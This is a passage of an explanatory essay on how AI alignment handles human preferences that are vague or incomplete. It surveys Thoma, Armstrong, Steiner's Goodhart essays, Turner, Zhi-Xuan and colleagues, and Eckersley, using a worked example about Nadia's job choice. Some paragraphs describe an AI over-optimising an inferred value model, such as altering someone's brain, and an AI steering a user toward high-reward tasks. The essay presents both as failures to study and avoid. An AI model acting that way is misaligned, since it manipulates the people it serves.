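Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because in each choice 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes, and the other 11 present the same alternatives both times. To satisfy the theory, the person must become either bolder in the first choice or more cautious in the second. The theory doesn't favour either change, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about the person favours one over the other.

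When an analyst makes such a choice for someone else, the analyst's own values are likely to affect it. Thoma notes that writers on "nudging" tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack. Thoma also notes that some methods for correcting risky choices push people towards ignoring risk altogether. There may be good reasons for either policy, but an economist who adopts one is no longer simply deferring to what people want.

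Thoma considers two honest alternatives. An economist could openly add values that don't come from the person, subject to democratic control. Or the economist could accept a partial ranking, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do. In their framework, one option is better for someone than another if the person consistently chooses it over the other in different contexts, setting aside clear mistakes such as those caused by false beliefs. Someone still has to decide what counts as a clear mistake. The framework ranks fewer options than a utility function would, but economists have still used it to give advice about the default settings of pension plans. In Nadia's case, it would probably rank keeping her hand above losing it and leave the four-day week unranked.

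### Learning values without "True Values"

Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, accepts that human preferences are underdefined and proposes that designers state their normative assumptions and construct a utility function from them. According to a comment on one of Steiner's essays, Armstrong wants a utility function because an agent that maximises one has no reason, on reflection, to change how it chooses. An agent whose preferences have gaps might later fill them in a way that nobody intended. Stating the assumptions also allows other people to dispute them. But the function will rank options that the person's own values leave unranked, and an AI that uses only the function can't tell which rankings came from the person and which from the designer.

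Steiner thinks the search for one correct function is a mistake. The final essay of a series on Goodhart's law, *Goodhart*, proposes to "figure out how to do value learning without needing True Values at all". Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a measure tends to separate it from what we wanted it to measure. If a school tries only to raise scores on a 100-question test, its pupils may learn those 100 answers and little else. For AI, the law seems to imply that any small error in a machine's account of our values will grow into a disaster as the machine optimises harder for that account.

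On Steiner's view, this way of putting it wrongly assumes that there is one true set of values that an AI could miss, when we can only compare some inferred values with others. Many models of a person are acceptable, and they mostly agree about ordinary life but disagree about strange circumstances. For example, U₁ and U₂ might agree about nearly everything in Nadia's present life and disagree completely about whether an AI should alter her brain so that she enjoys working 80 hours a week. An AI that searches hard for the highest score on one model is likely to end up in such circumstances. Steiner wants the AI to avoid them and to aim for "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that we can reasonably ascribe to people.

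Steiner would also have the AI learn people's meta-preferences, which include their preferences about how others should interpret them. For example, Nadia might want the AI to trust what she tells her friend over what she tells her manager. Learning this would settle some cases without the designer having to decide. Steiner accepts that the proposal is circular, since the AI needs a model of Nadia to learn how she wants it to model her. But different starting models could lead to different results, much as different procedures of reflection can, so someone has to choose the starting model.

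Staying close to familiar situations also has limits. As a commenter pointed out, sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner doesn't claim to have a finished design. The problems left open in the essay include how to find models of people as agents within an AI's larger model of the world, and how to compare preferences stated in different concepts.

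Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that a brain contains anything fit to be maximised. Turner thinks of a value as an influence on decisions in certain contexts. Someone who values sweets has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. These dispositions guide the person towards sweets, but they needn't assign a score to every possible future. If a machine searched for whatever stimulated them most strongly, it would probably find some bizarre input that triggered them, and the person might get no sweets.

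If Turner is right, even a perfect measurement of a value signal in Karl's brain would not give an AI a quantity to maximise. Turner also argues that values don't have to be exact to be effective. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both will work hard at school. This explains why people with vague values manage well enough from day to day. The argument is less helpful to someone who has to choose for Nadia when her ambition favours A and her love of free time favours B, because a list of the influences on her decisions doesn't determine how much each should count.

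### Social roles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose that alignment should stop targeting preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes don't determine a preference. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments indicating that real people have such gaps in their preferences.

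They think an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. If Nadia asks whether to take the promotion or the half-time job, it should explain what each would involve and leave the decision to her, without pretending to know which is better. It might also refuse to help her harm a colleague, however much she wanted to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current training methods partly work this way. The people who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which would make their own lives go better.

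This is a good answer to much of the problem. Human assistants work well for their clients without needing anyone to write down the clients' utility functions. But "good assistant" is vague too. Some people would want an assistant to mention that Nadia has complained about long hours, and others would call that interference. Its advantage is that it is a public standard, which people can discuss, write down and revise without claiming to have discovered what Nadia wanted all along. But the standard can't remove every choice, because an assistant that summarises two jobs still has to decide which facts to put first.

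Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that gaps in an AI's preferences might even make it safer. Suppose a system does Nadia's accounts, plans her holidays, and adds up its rewards from both. If accounts earn more reward, it has an incentive to steer her towards asking for them. They propose that it should rank all outcomes that involve the same schedule of tasks, but have no preference between outcomes that involve different schedules. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks she gives it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

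More recent work continues this criticism of preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat people's preferences as homogeneous and static, and leave the values behind them unexamined. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick models of value" for institutions as well as AI. A thick concept, such as honesty or health, both describes and evaluates something, so it carries more information than a bare ranking. This extra information might help an AI explain why A and B are hard to compare, but it would not by itself rank them.

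### When one utility function is good enough

A single utility function can still be a useful idealisation, partly because it needs only one number for each outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a bare list of comparisons would need far more space and give little guidance in new situations. They also think one function is often adequate for a limited task, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort.

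A single function can also preserve every determinate ranking. Suppose an AI maximises a weighted average of all the functions in the set, with every weight above zero. If Y is determinately better than X, then Y scores higher on every function and so has a higher average, which means the AI will never choose X while Y is available. The single function goes wrong only if the set was wrong, or if someone mistakes the rankings it adds for facts about the person.

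That mistake matters more when the stakes are high. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. Eckersley's reason was that, according to several theorems, every formal definition of what is good for a population violates strong ethical intuitions. This argument is about populations, but a precise function can be just as misleading about one person. If the weight on U₁ rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best option for Nadia changes from C to A, and her score on U₂ falls from 6 to 0.

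An engineer can check for this by running the AI's calculation with many different weights. If the same option ranks first every time, the extra precision has done no harm. If the top option changes, Nadia's values probably don't settle the question, and the AI should ask her before it accepts the promotion on her behalf.
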